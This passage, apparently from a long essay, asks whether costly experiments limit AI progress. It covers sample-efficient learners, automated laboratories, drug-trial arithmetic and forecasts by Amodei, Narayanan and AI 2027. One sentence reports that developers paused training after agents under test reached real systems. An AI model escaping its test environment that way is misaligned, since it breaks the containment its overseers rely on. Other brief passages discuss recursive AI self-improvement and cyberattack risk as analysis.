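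BBF gets its efficiency largely by learning from the same experiences many times. It makes eight learning updates for every action, while DQN made one for every four actions, so BBF makes 32 times as many per action. A network trained so often on so few experiences tends to fit the earliest ones too closely, and then it can't learn properly from later ones. BBF therefore resets part of its network at regular intervals, moves the rest halfway towards random values, and relearns from its stored records. It also uses a much larger network than earlier programs of its type. This approach uses more computing to make up for having less experience. Training took about six hours on one graphics processor for less than two hours of play.

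These programs also started with no prior knowledge, whereas the tester already knew what a ladder or an enemy was. A learner with some general knowledge should need even less practice. In the 2026 experiments, Codex, which could read each game's code, needed no practice on some tasks.

Even with these savings, Atari's methods need too many trials for a hospital. A doctor who starts 35,000 treatments in a career would need almost three careers to make 100,000 such decisions. More importantly, the programs could lose any number of times. When a character died, the game restarted and the program had learned from the death. EfficientZero and BBF show that a learner can manage with far fewer trials, which answers the objection that experiments are costly. They don't show that it can learn without fatal mistakes, and the only penalty either program faced for one was lost points.

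### Choosing the next experiment

The Atari programs save trials mainly by learning more from what has already happened. A learner can also save them by choosing what to try next. If an engineer has to find out why a rocket engine shut down, the most useful test is the one whose result she can't predict. The method has four steps:

1. Give each hypothesis a probability.
2. For each possible test, work out how likely each result is and how uncertain the engineer would still be after seeing it.
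3. Run the test that is expected to reduce the uncertainty most.
4. Update the probabilities and start again.

In symbols, the expected information from test *x* is

$$I(x) = H - \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, H_y$$

where *H* is the present uncertainty in bits, *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the test gives the result *y*, and *H*ᵧ is the uncertainty that would remain after it. Suppose the cause is a valve with probability 50%, a fuel line with probability 30% or a sensor with probability 20%, and a reliable test exists for each. Testing the valve gives 1 bit on average, testing the fuel line 0.88 and testing the sensor 0.72, so the valve comes first. If the valve test takes ten days and the fuel line test takes two, the fuel line wins, because it gives 0.44 bits a day against 0.1.

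Often the aim is to find a good option, and then it would be wasteful to learn everything about the bad ones. Bayesian optimisation is the usual method for this. The learner fits a model to the results so far, and the model predicts a score for every untried option along with an uncertainty. The uncertainty is small for options that resemble tested ones and large for unfamiliar ones. The learner then scores each option by its expected improvement, the average amount by which it would beat the best result so far, counting a failure as zero:

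$$\mathrm{EI} = \sigma\left[\varphi(z) + z\,\Phi(z)\right], \qquad z = \frac{\mu - \text{best}}{\sigma}$$

Here μ is the prediction, σ is its uncertainty, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of *z*. The table gives an invented example in which the most heat-resistant protein found so far survives up to 60°C.

| Protein | Predicted limit | Uncertainty | Expected improvement |
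|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60°C | 1°C | 0.40°C |
| B | 58°C | 4°C | 0.79°C |
| C | 50°C | 5°C | 0.04°C |

The learner makes protein B next, although it predicts that B will be worse than A, because its prediction for B is more uncertain. Pessimism about uncertain options protects a program learning from old records, but a learner that can run the experiment favors them, since a disappointing protein uses up one test and a surprisingly good one is worth keeping.

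A laboratory at the University of Wisconsin–Madison has applied the same general idea to real proteins. According to Chemistry World's *Autonomous platform engineers enhanced proteins*, its robot could combine 34 pieces of DNA to make 1,352 different proteins. The team told the robot how much heat six of them could stand. It then chose a few to make, measured them, updated its model and chose again. The best proteins it found withstood at least 12°C more than the original six. The new designs changed more than 100 of the protein's building blocks on average, whereas directed evolution, the usual laboratory method, changes a few at a time. A learner can make changes that large only if its model already predicts fairly well which ones are worth testing.

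The idea predates current AI systems. The review *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* describes Eve, a robot scientist reported in 2015 that used statistics to pick out promising compounds instead of testing a whole library. Eve identified an anticancer compound that might also work against malaria. *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* describes a more recent system that improved an enzyme used in reading DNA. The share of its designs that worked rose from about 60% in the first round to 65% in the second and 70% in the third, and the best design made 37% fewer reading errors than a commercial enzyme. The increase suggests that the system was learning from each round, but three rounds are too few to show how long that would last.

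### Laboratories that run themselves

An automated laboratory connects this kind of selection to robots that run the experiments the learner chooses. One of the most elaborate is AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. *Nature* published the results on 4 November 2026, according to *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026). An earlier version appears in the preprint *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which gives more detail about how AutoDNA works.

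AutoDNA divides the work among several programs built on language models. One plans the experiment, while others search the literature, track the chemicals in stock and suggest why a result was poor. Two more write the code for the instruments, run it and check the results. The user only has to describe the goal in ordinary language.

Wu and colleagues asked AutoDNA to improve a method of building DNA one letter at a time with an enzyme. Small gains matter because losses at each step compound. If each step works 93% of the time, 56% of eight-letter strands come out complete, compared with 85% if each step works 98% of the time. AutoDNA first compared two washing liquids. It then added a detergent, more of a cobalt compound that helps the enzyme, and more of the enzyme and the DNA letters. The yield per step rose from 93.0% to 98.0%. In the fifth round, AutoDNA shortened the reaction to save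 time, but the yield fell slightly and it stopped.

This was about as good as the best result that human chemists had reported, so it is evidence of human-level skill with few trials but not of superhuman skill. The language models had also read the literature, which gave them a much better start than AlphaZero, which began with random moves. AutoDNA also saved time by running similar procedures side by side, which cut the search from about 24 hours to under seven.

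In a longer demonstration, the laboratory stored an eight-word quotation in DNA and read it back. This took 162.9 hours, 25 instruments and 9,365 operations (11,382 in the *Nature* version), and people only refilled the chemicals. That is slow for one sentence, but the run shows that the equipment can work for days without a person correcting it.

The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* reports that a system from a group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden first searched about 60,000 recorded facts about baker's yeast for logical patterns. It combined these with measurements of the chemicals inside the cells to produce 1,933 candidate hypotheses. A language model later helped design the tests and translate them into instructions for the robots.

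Several predictions failed, but one failure led to a new hypothesis. The system had predicted that the amino acid glutamate would protect yeast from formic acid, but the result did not support the predicted mechanism. The researchers fed the new measurements back into the system, which ranked the substances that might better explain resistance and picked out one called aminoadipate. In the next experiment, yeast exposed to formic acid grew about 7% better for each added millimole per litre of aminoadipate. This partly answers titotal's objection, because the system found a hypothesis it had not started with. It could do so because it had measured many substances in each culture. A record of whether the yeast grew would not have suggested which substance to test next.

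The Chalmers system also stores every result, including failures. When it proposed that another amino acid, proline, protected yeast from formic acid, its database already held measurements of this from when the team had used proline as a control. The old data contradicted the idea, so the system gave the experiment a low priority. Repeating a measurement whose result is already known is expected to add almost no information.

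PoLARIS, which Milad Abolhasani's group built at North Carolina State University, is much faster. It makes tiny lead-free crystals that emit light, and each experiment runs in a separate droplet flowing through a narrow tube. Perovskite-Info's *AI-driven microfluidic platform accelerates discovery of bright lead-free perovskite nanoplatelets* reports 120 experiments in one 12-hour run, or one every six minutes, among billions of possible recipes. PoLARIS found brighter crystals, but it tested so small a share of the recipes that nobody can say how far these are from the brightest possible. That might not matter to a manufacturer.

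OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran far more trials, using the language model GPT-5 to design mixtures that make a protein without living cells. OpenAI explains that the protein-making machinery works in a prepared liquid, so researchers can run many tests quickly and measure the results the same day. According to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, GPT-5 tested more than 36,000 different mixtures in two months and cut the cost of the protein by about 40% compared with an earlier benchmark from a Stanford laboratory. WKNO's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (2026) reports more than 30,000 experiments in six months, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

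Unlike AutoDNA's result, this one surpassed a published human result. But it provides little evidence about sample efficiency, because the comparison is of final costs, not of how many tests each side needed. Nobody outside the project had reviewed the paper when WKNO reported on it.

| Laboratory | One trial | Reported scale | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDNA | A DNA-building reaction | Five rounds of improvement; a separate run of 9,365 operations | Refilled the chemicals |
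| Chalmers | A yeast culture with added chemicals | 1,933 hypotheses, with tests on five amino acids | Set the scope, chose the amino acids, moved sample plates, refilled supplies |
| PoLARIS | One droplet | 120 experiments in 12 hours | Chose the starting materials |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | A mixture that makes a protein | Over 36,000 mixtures | Set the question and the constraints |

The last column understates the work, because it leaves out building the laboratories. It is also not typical of the field. *Artificial Intelligence agents for biological research*, a survey, finds that human experts still largely control the experiments in most systems. At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, setting up an experiment on an automated robot is "surprisingly slow", according to the laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026).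 Its researchers built AutoLabs, a group of AI programs that turns a scientist's goal into instructions for the robot.

In the AutoLabs team's own tests (*AutoLabs*), versions of the system that reasoned step by step made over 85% fewer numerical errors on complex tasks than versions that did not, and the best versions produced procedures close to those written by experts. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Inside AutoLabs* that the system still needs an expert to check its work. A wrong quantity matters more in an automated laboratory than in a manual one, because a robot can repeat it in hundreds of samples before anyone checks.

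Errors can also get into the conclusions. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes the A-Lab at Berkeley running past midnight with nobody present. The lab published its first results in *Nature* in 2023, and outside chemists disputed whether the materials it reported were new. If a learner misreads its measurements, taking more of them only makes it more confident in the mistake.

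### Reactions and cells, but not patients

These laboratories mostly weaken premise 2, not premise 3. Their learners still need real trials, but the trials have become small, cheap and quick. A droplet gives a result in minutes and harms nobody, and the next droplet starts afresh, like a new game of chess. The Wisconsin robot uses a cell-free system, so it could even make a protein that would kill any living cell that produced it. In chemistry and in much of cell biology, a search-based learner can therefore learn from real trials in numbers that would have seemed impossible a few decades ago.

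Trials on patients are harder to speed up, because robots can handle samples faster but can't make a disease run its course sooner. Doctors could learn more from each patient by measuring hundreds of substances in the blood, much as the Chalmers group does with yeast, but this helps only if those substances predict whether the patient will recover. Finding that out takes the same slow trials as validating any other surrogate endpoint.

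Expected improvement is a poor rule for choosing experiments that could kill someone. It scores every failure as zero, whether a protein falls apart or a patient dies, so it favours uncertain options without accounting for the harm they might do. A researcher can add a penalty for harm, or rule out any dose whose risk is too high. Either change makes the learner avoid the least familiar treatments, which are often the ones it would learn most from.

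Some trials on people remain possible. Ethics committees generally allow researchers to assign patients to one of two treatments at random when experts don't know which is better, which is also when the comparison is expected to give the most information. The learner can't run any trial it likes and still has to wait for the outcome, but in these cases it doesn't have to choose between learning and treating patients well.

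Suppose a drug takes three years of laboratory work and seven years of trials in people. If an automated laboratory worked a hundred times faster, the three years would shrink to eleven days, but the whole process would still take just over seven years. The laboratory could use the time saved to compare far more molecules, and the drug that entered trials might be much better as a result. But trials of a drug meant to slow ageing would take decades.

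## What costly experiments imply for forecasts of AI capability

Nearly everyone who forecasts the effects of AI accepts that experiments on cells, machines and people take time. They disagree about how much progress has to wait for such experiments, and about how soon an AI could find ways around them. As a result, some forecasters expect medicine to change completely within ten years, while others expect it to take several decades.

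### One premise, several forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change most fields over decades, even if AI systems keep improving quickly. Narayanan's slides divide the path from an invention to its effects into four stages, each with its own limits on speed. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, but tend to crowd into the same few ideas. Companies build products from it, such as AI code editors, but a system that can do a task may not do it reliably. Early users then have to learn to use the product safely, and finally organisations and laws have to adapt. He compares this process to the electrification of factories, whose owners had to reorganise the work to benefit from electric power.

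Costly trials matter most in the step from method to product, because a product becomes reliable by failing in real use. Narayanan and Kapoor found that AI tools for predicting conditions such as sepsis, an example mentioned in the magazine Prospect, often fail once hospitals start using them. Other delays have little to do with learning. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the costs of not modernising it have become obvious. An AI that had learned everything it needed in a simulator would still have to wait for institutions like that to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be wrong that costly trials limit how fast AI learns and still be right that its effects will take decades.

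Economic data so far don't provide much of a test of these forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that people who expect rapid adoption point to ChatGPT reaching 100 million users within two months. They add that electricity took decades to raise measured productivity, so weak early figures are normal even for a technology that later transforms the economy. People who expect rapid adoption and people who expect slow adoption therefore both expect small effects at this stage. They disagree about whether future systems could adapt to each organisation and remove the obstacles to their own use.

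The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Dario Amodei in February 2026, suspects that people attribute to slow adoption what is really caused by AI's missing abilities. Employers pay people about $50 trillion a year, although a new employee may take months to become useful and may turn out to be a poor choice. An AI could read a company's files in minutes, and once one copy had proved itself, the company could hire a thousand more. Patel still hires people for simple work with text because he can't train an AI on the job as he would train a person. If he is right, slow adoption is partly a sign that AI systems learn too little from each attempt, one of the weaknesses that premise 3 depends on. Amodei replied that a coding agent can read the company's code and so pick up much of what a new employee would have to learn, and that large firms adopt even excellent tools months later than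 start-ups because their lawyers and security staff have to approve them.

Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he has a commercial interest in optimism about AI, but he accepts most of premise 2. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He argues that it would still be held back because cells and animals develop at a fixed speed and one experiment often has to wait for the result of another. Particle physicists already lack the data to choose between their theories, and smarter physicists could do little about that except build a bigger accelerator sooner.

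He still predicts that such a system would produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He thinks more than half of the progress in biology comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene editor CRISPR, and that talent limits these discoveries more than experiments do. As evidence, he notes that the same few researchers keep making them, and that biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. He argues that most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so a huge number of AI researchers could work on many at once and make them at ten times the present rate.

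The claim about talent is the weakest part of this argument because it relies on famous successes and leaves out the clever ideas that failed in the laboratory. The 25 years also included experiments that smarter researchers might have run sooner but could not have skipped. Researchers at Danisco, a food company that makes yoghurt cultures, did not show that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses until 2007, and biologists then had to learn how it cuts DNA before they could aim it at other genes.

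Amodei's view of the limits also explains why he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. Parallel work can greatly increase the number of discoveries, but it can't shorten a chain in which each experiment depends on the last.

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, leaves slow experiments until last. A fictional company uses its AI agents first to write code and then to do AI research, which needs computers but no patients or prototypes. Each generation of agents helps build a better one. By the time the company turns to robots and factories, its systems are far better than any human researcher. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discuss this kind of self-improvement because they focus on limits outside the AI systems. In the scenario, a sufficiently capable system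 overcomes those limits much faster than people ever have.

### How much one slow step costs

Suppose that a drug takes ten years to develop, four in the laboratory and six in clinical trials. If AI makes the laboratory work ten times faster, the four years shrink to 0.4 and patients get the drug after 6.4 years, a saving of 3.6. In general, if trials take a share *f* of the total time and everything else becomes *k* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

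$$S = \frac{1}{f + \dfrac{1-f}{k}}$$

Here *S* is 1.56, and it can never exceed 1/0.6, or 1.67. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Real drugs may spend longer in trials. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), says that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline. With four years of laboratory work, the saving would still be 3.6 years.

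As Teslo argues, the success rate of trials is separate from their length. If 100 drugs enter trials every year and 10% succeed, patients get 10 new drugs a year. If 50% succeeded, patients would get 50, but each drug would still take as long to test.

The table combines the two effects. It assumes that AI cuts the laboratory work to 0.4 years and raises the success rate to 50%, while companies keep starting trials of 100 drugs a year. Drugs already in trials finish on the old schedule and succeed at the old rate.

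| | New drugs within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| With AI, six-year trials | 50 | 244 | 744 |
| With AI, one-year trials | 230 | 494 | 994 |

With six-year trials, no AI-discovered drug reaches patients in the first five years. After 20 years, patients have almost four times as many new drugs as they would have without AI, and shorter trials would add only about a third more. Slow trials mostly delay the benefit, and its eventual size depends much more on the success rate than on trial length.

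By this measure, 50 to 100 years of progress in ten years would mean 500 to 1,000 new drugs. One-year trials and a success rate five times higher would yield close to 500. To reach 1,000, companies would also have to test more than twice as many drugs a year, or more than five times as many if trials still took six years. Counting drugs is a crude measure, since a cure for Alzheimer's disease would matter more than ten slightly better painkillers.

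A success rate of 50% is also harder to reach than it may seem. By Teslo's figures, about 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed, and 57.8% of Phase III trials do, which suggests that about 17% of drugs get through the earlier stages. Even if every Phase III trial succeeded, the overall rate would rise only to about 17%, so AI would mainly have to get better at predicting which drugs deserve a large trial. Teslo points out that AI needs data from human trials to learn this, so better predictions also have to wait for trials.

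### Can intelligence replace trials?

Economists use weak-link models for cases like this. In such a model, production requires several tasks, and improving one of them does little for the total while another stays slow. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. A standard version is

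$$Y = \left(a\,x^{\rho} + (1-a)\,y^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

For the drug example, let *x* be the speed of the laboratory work and *y* the speed of the trials, both starting at 1, and let *a* be 0.4. *Y* is the speed of the whole process, and ρ describes how well one task can replace the other. At ρ = −1, the formula is Amdahl's law. If ρ is above zero, enough laboratory work can make up for a shortage of trials. The table shows what happens to *Y* when AI speeds up the laboratory work and the trials stay at their original speed.

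| How well laboratory work replaces trials | Laboratory 20% faster | 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly (ρ = −1) | 1.07 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Moderately well (ρ close to 0) | 1.08 | 2.5 | 16 |
| Well (ρ = 0.5) | 1.08 | 3.5 | 176 |

The three cases are almost the same for small improvements but differ by a factor of about 100 for very large ones. Nobody could therefore have used the modest speed-ups that AI provided in its early years to work out which case was correct. Two forecasters can agree on all the existing data and still make very different predictions about a much more capable system.

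Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast fits the top row. Amodei thinks the top row describes the early years, but that AI will gradually find ways around the other limits. For example, it might develop cell experiments that answer questions which now require live animals, or design better clinical trials. If so, ρ would rise over time. This is plausible, since people usually find more substitutes for a scarce resource the longer they look, but it is the part of his forecast with the least evidence.

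He does give reasons to expect shorter trials. Most of their slowness, he argues, comes from having to measure the effects of drugs that barely work. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks they could arguably have done it in about two. He allows about a year from start to finish for a drug that works very well. (Teslo attributes the one-year figure to Amodei's interview with Patel, but in the transcript Patel is the one who supposes that trials take a year. Amodei says only that they will go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast".)

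The vaccines are a favourable example. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,000 people in their main trial and needed only 170 cases of the disease to show that the vaccine was about 95% effective. The cases came within months because the virus was spreading widely. A trial of an equally effective vaccine against a rare disease might have taken many years to reach 170 cases. Amodei recognises the same difficulty with ageing. He thinks the most important need may be a reliable biological marker that researchers can measure quickly and that drugs can't improve without slowing ageing itself.

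By 2026 Amodei was putting more emphasis on regulation. He proposes that agencies decide in advance what evidence would persuade them to accept AI simulations in place of some steps, such as toxicity tests in several animal species or part of the search for the right dose. He also wants them to consider control groups built from existing data, so that trials need fewer participants. Without reform, he expects AI to "jam or overload" the system with new drugs. His forecast therefore depends partly on governments changing their rules, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect some of the most uncertain delays there. Amodei told Patel that he was less worried about this in rich countries, because regulators find it hard to stop something that is clearly better and makes a lot of money. He worries more about poor countries, and noted that the world still hasn't eradicated polio after 50 years of vaccines.

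Anthropic's spending suggests that Amodei takes such delays seriously. He told Patel that AI with the abilities of "a country of geniuses in a data center" might exist within one or two years, but could take another one or two, or at most five, to earn trillions of dollars. A company that ordered computers expecting revenue to keep growing tenfold a year could go bankrupt if the growth came a year late. He said Anthropic therefore buys fewer computers than its fastest forecast would justify.

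### Cheap checks and costly ones

If costly trials hold AI back, it should improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer at almost no cost. Amodei expects roughly this pattern. He is very confident about tasks with verifiable results, such as coding. He has a little doubt about planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel, but only a little, because he already sees models carry skills over from verifiable tasks to ones like these.

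Mathematics comes closest to the conditions of chess because a program called Lean can check a formal proof exactly, line by line. Google DeepMind used Lean to train AlphaProof, a program based on AlphaZero's method, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. AlphaProof practised on tens of millions of mathematical statements and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, although it needed days while the students had hours. AlphaZero's method can therefore work outside games if the checks are exact and take little computing. More general language models have since overtaken AlphaProof, and by autumn 2026 the best of them had solved nearly every problem in a collection that professional mathematicians had written to be too hard for AI.

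Software is also quick to check, because a programmer can run a test in seconds. Amodei writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The effect on finished work is smaller. In the February 2026 interview, Patel cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools but got about 20% less done, and he asked why there was no flood of new software. Amodei replied that the gains within Anthropic were unambiguous. He then estimated that coding models made work perhaps 15% to 20% faster overall, up from about 5% six months earlier.

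The 2025 study used tools that were soon out of date, so it is weak evidence about later ones. But a weak link would also explain part of the gap between code and finished products. A test can show whether a program does what its author specified, but a company can only find out whether anyone wants to use it by releasing it.

Results from physical laboratories are more mixed. Automated laboratories can improve enzymes and crystals within days, but people do most laboratory work by hand, where advice from AI may help less. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of virology tasks. About half could use language models, while the others had only the internet. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core series. The AI group did somewhat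 better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain the differences.

So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit. Its best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Trials on people also fall behind the technology. In this one, the novices worked in summer 2025, and AI companies had replaced the models by the time the results came out.

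Drugs take the longest. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) reports on 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed Phase I trials, which mainly test safety. Of these, 21 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In Phase II, which begins to test whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about normal. With only ten molecules, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. AI seems to have made it easier to design molecules that people can tolerate, but the results showed no sign yet of the higher overall success rate that the calculation above assumes.

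The most advanced examples fit the argument fairly well. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, and AI helped choose both the molecule and its target in the body. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, average lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 on a placebo, but each group had only about 18 people. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, has gone further, and in December 2025 the drug company Takeda announced that it had succeeded in Phase III trials. Its developers found it with physical simulation and machine learning, so not everyone would call it AI-designed. Doctors can see within 16 weeks whether a patient's skin has cleared, yet the Phase III trials took about two years.

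| Field | What it takes to check an answer | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Seconds, for a formal proof | Solutions to nearly all of a set of research-level problems |
| Software | Seconds for a test, much longer to learn whether people use the program | Most of the code at major AI companies, but a disputed gain in finished work |
| Automated laboratories | Minutes to days | Some results that match or beat published human ones |
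| Laboratory work by novices | Weeks of work by hand | No clear benefit from mid-2025 models |
| New drugs | Years | More molecules that pass safety tests, no clear gain in effectiveness |

The pattern matches the argument, but there are possible explanations other than easy checking. AI companies employ programmers and sell to them, so they have good reason to work hardest on code, and the internet contains far more code and mathematics than usable patient records. Forecasting also fits the argument less well, because language models caught up with professional forecasters in 2026 even though they could not create new elections or oil prices to practise on.

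### AI research and harmful uses

AI research shares features with both ends of the table. In a typical experiment, researchers train a small model with one change and measure the effect. This takes hours or days, a failure wastes only computing time, and they can start again from exactly the same point. It is therefore reasonable to expect, as *AI 2027* does, that AI could speed up its own development before it speeds up medicine.

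But computing time is expensive. A company can afford few full-size training runs, so researchers test ideas on small models and hope the results hold for large ones, much as doctors use a surrogate endpoint. At one point in *AI 2027*, the fictional company has 300,000 copies of an AI researcher that each think 50 times as fast as a person, equivalent to about 15 million people. Yet research goes only about 50 times as fast as it would without them, because the copies share a limited supply of chips for their experiments. Amodei makes a similar point by citing Amdahl's law, and he expects the speed-up to grow smoothly as developers remove one obstacle after another. Digital trials are not always harmless either. In 2026, developers paused some training after agents they were testing reached real systems.

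Cotra thinks a speed-up inside AI companies could leave everyone else with little warning. She worries most about a future in which companies use AI almost entirely for AI research, so its effects on the outside world stay small until they suddenly become very large. Narayanan predicts that the effects on the rest of the world will be gradual whatever happens inside the companies. He said he would substantially change his mind if company records showed AI systems quickly taking on broad responsibility, including making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money.

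Cotra also says that AI will take a long time to reach the last doctor's office or law firm, because the most cautious adopters determine when that happens. But the first serious harm could come much earlier, because criminals don't wait for a regulator or an ethics committee. Narayanan agrees that the world is badly prepared for pandemics, but he is unsure how much AI adds to the danger. He would rather control the materials an attacker needs than pause AI development.

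Physical obstacles also slow attackers down, as the novices' results suggest, but they offer much less protection against attacks on computers. Someone trying to break into a network can often fail a thousand times, lose almost nothing, and learn from each attempt, even when the victim's losses are large. Amodei considers Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own models, proof that the most advanced systems pose real risks to cybersecurity. Costly trials may therefore delay a new cancer drug by years without delaying a new way to attack a hospital's computers.
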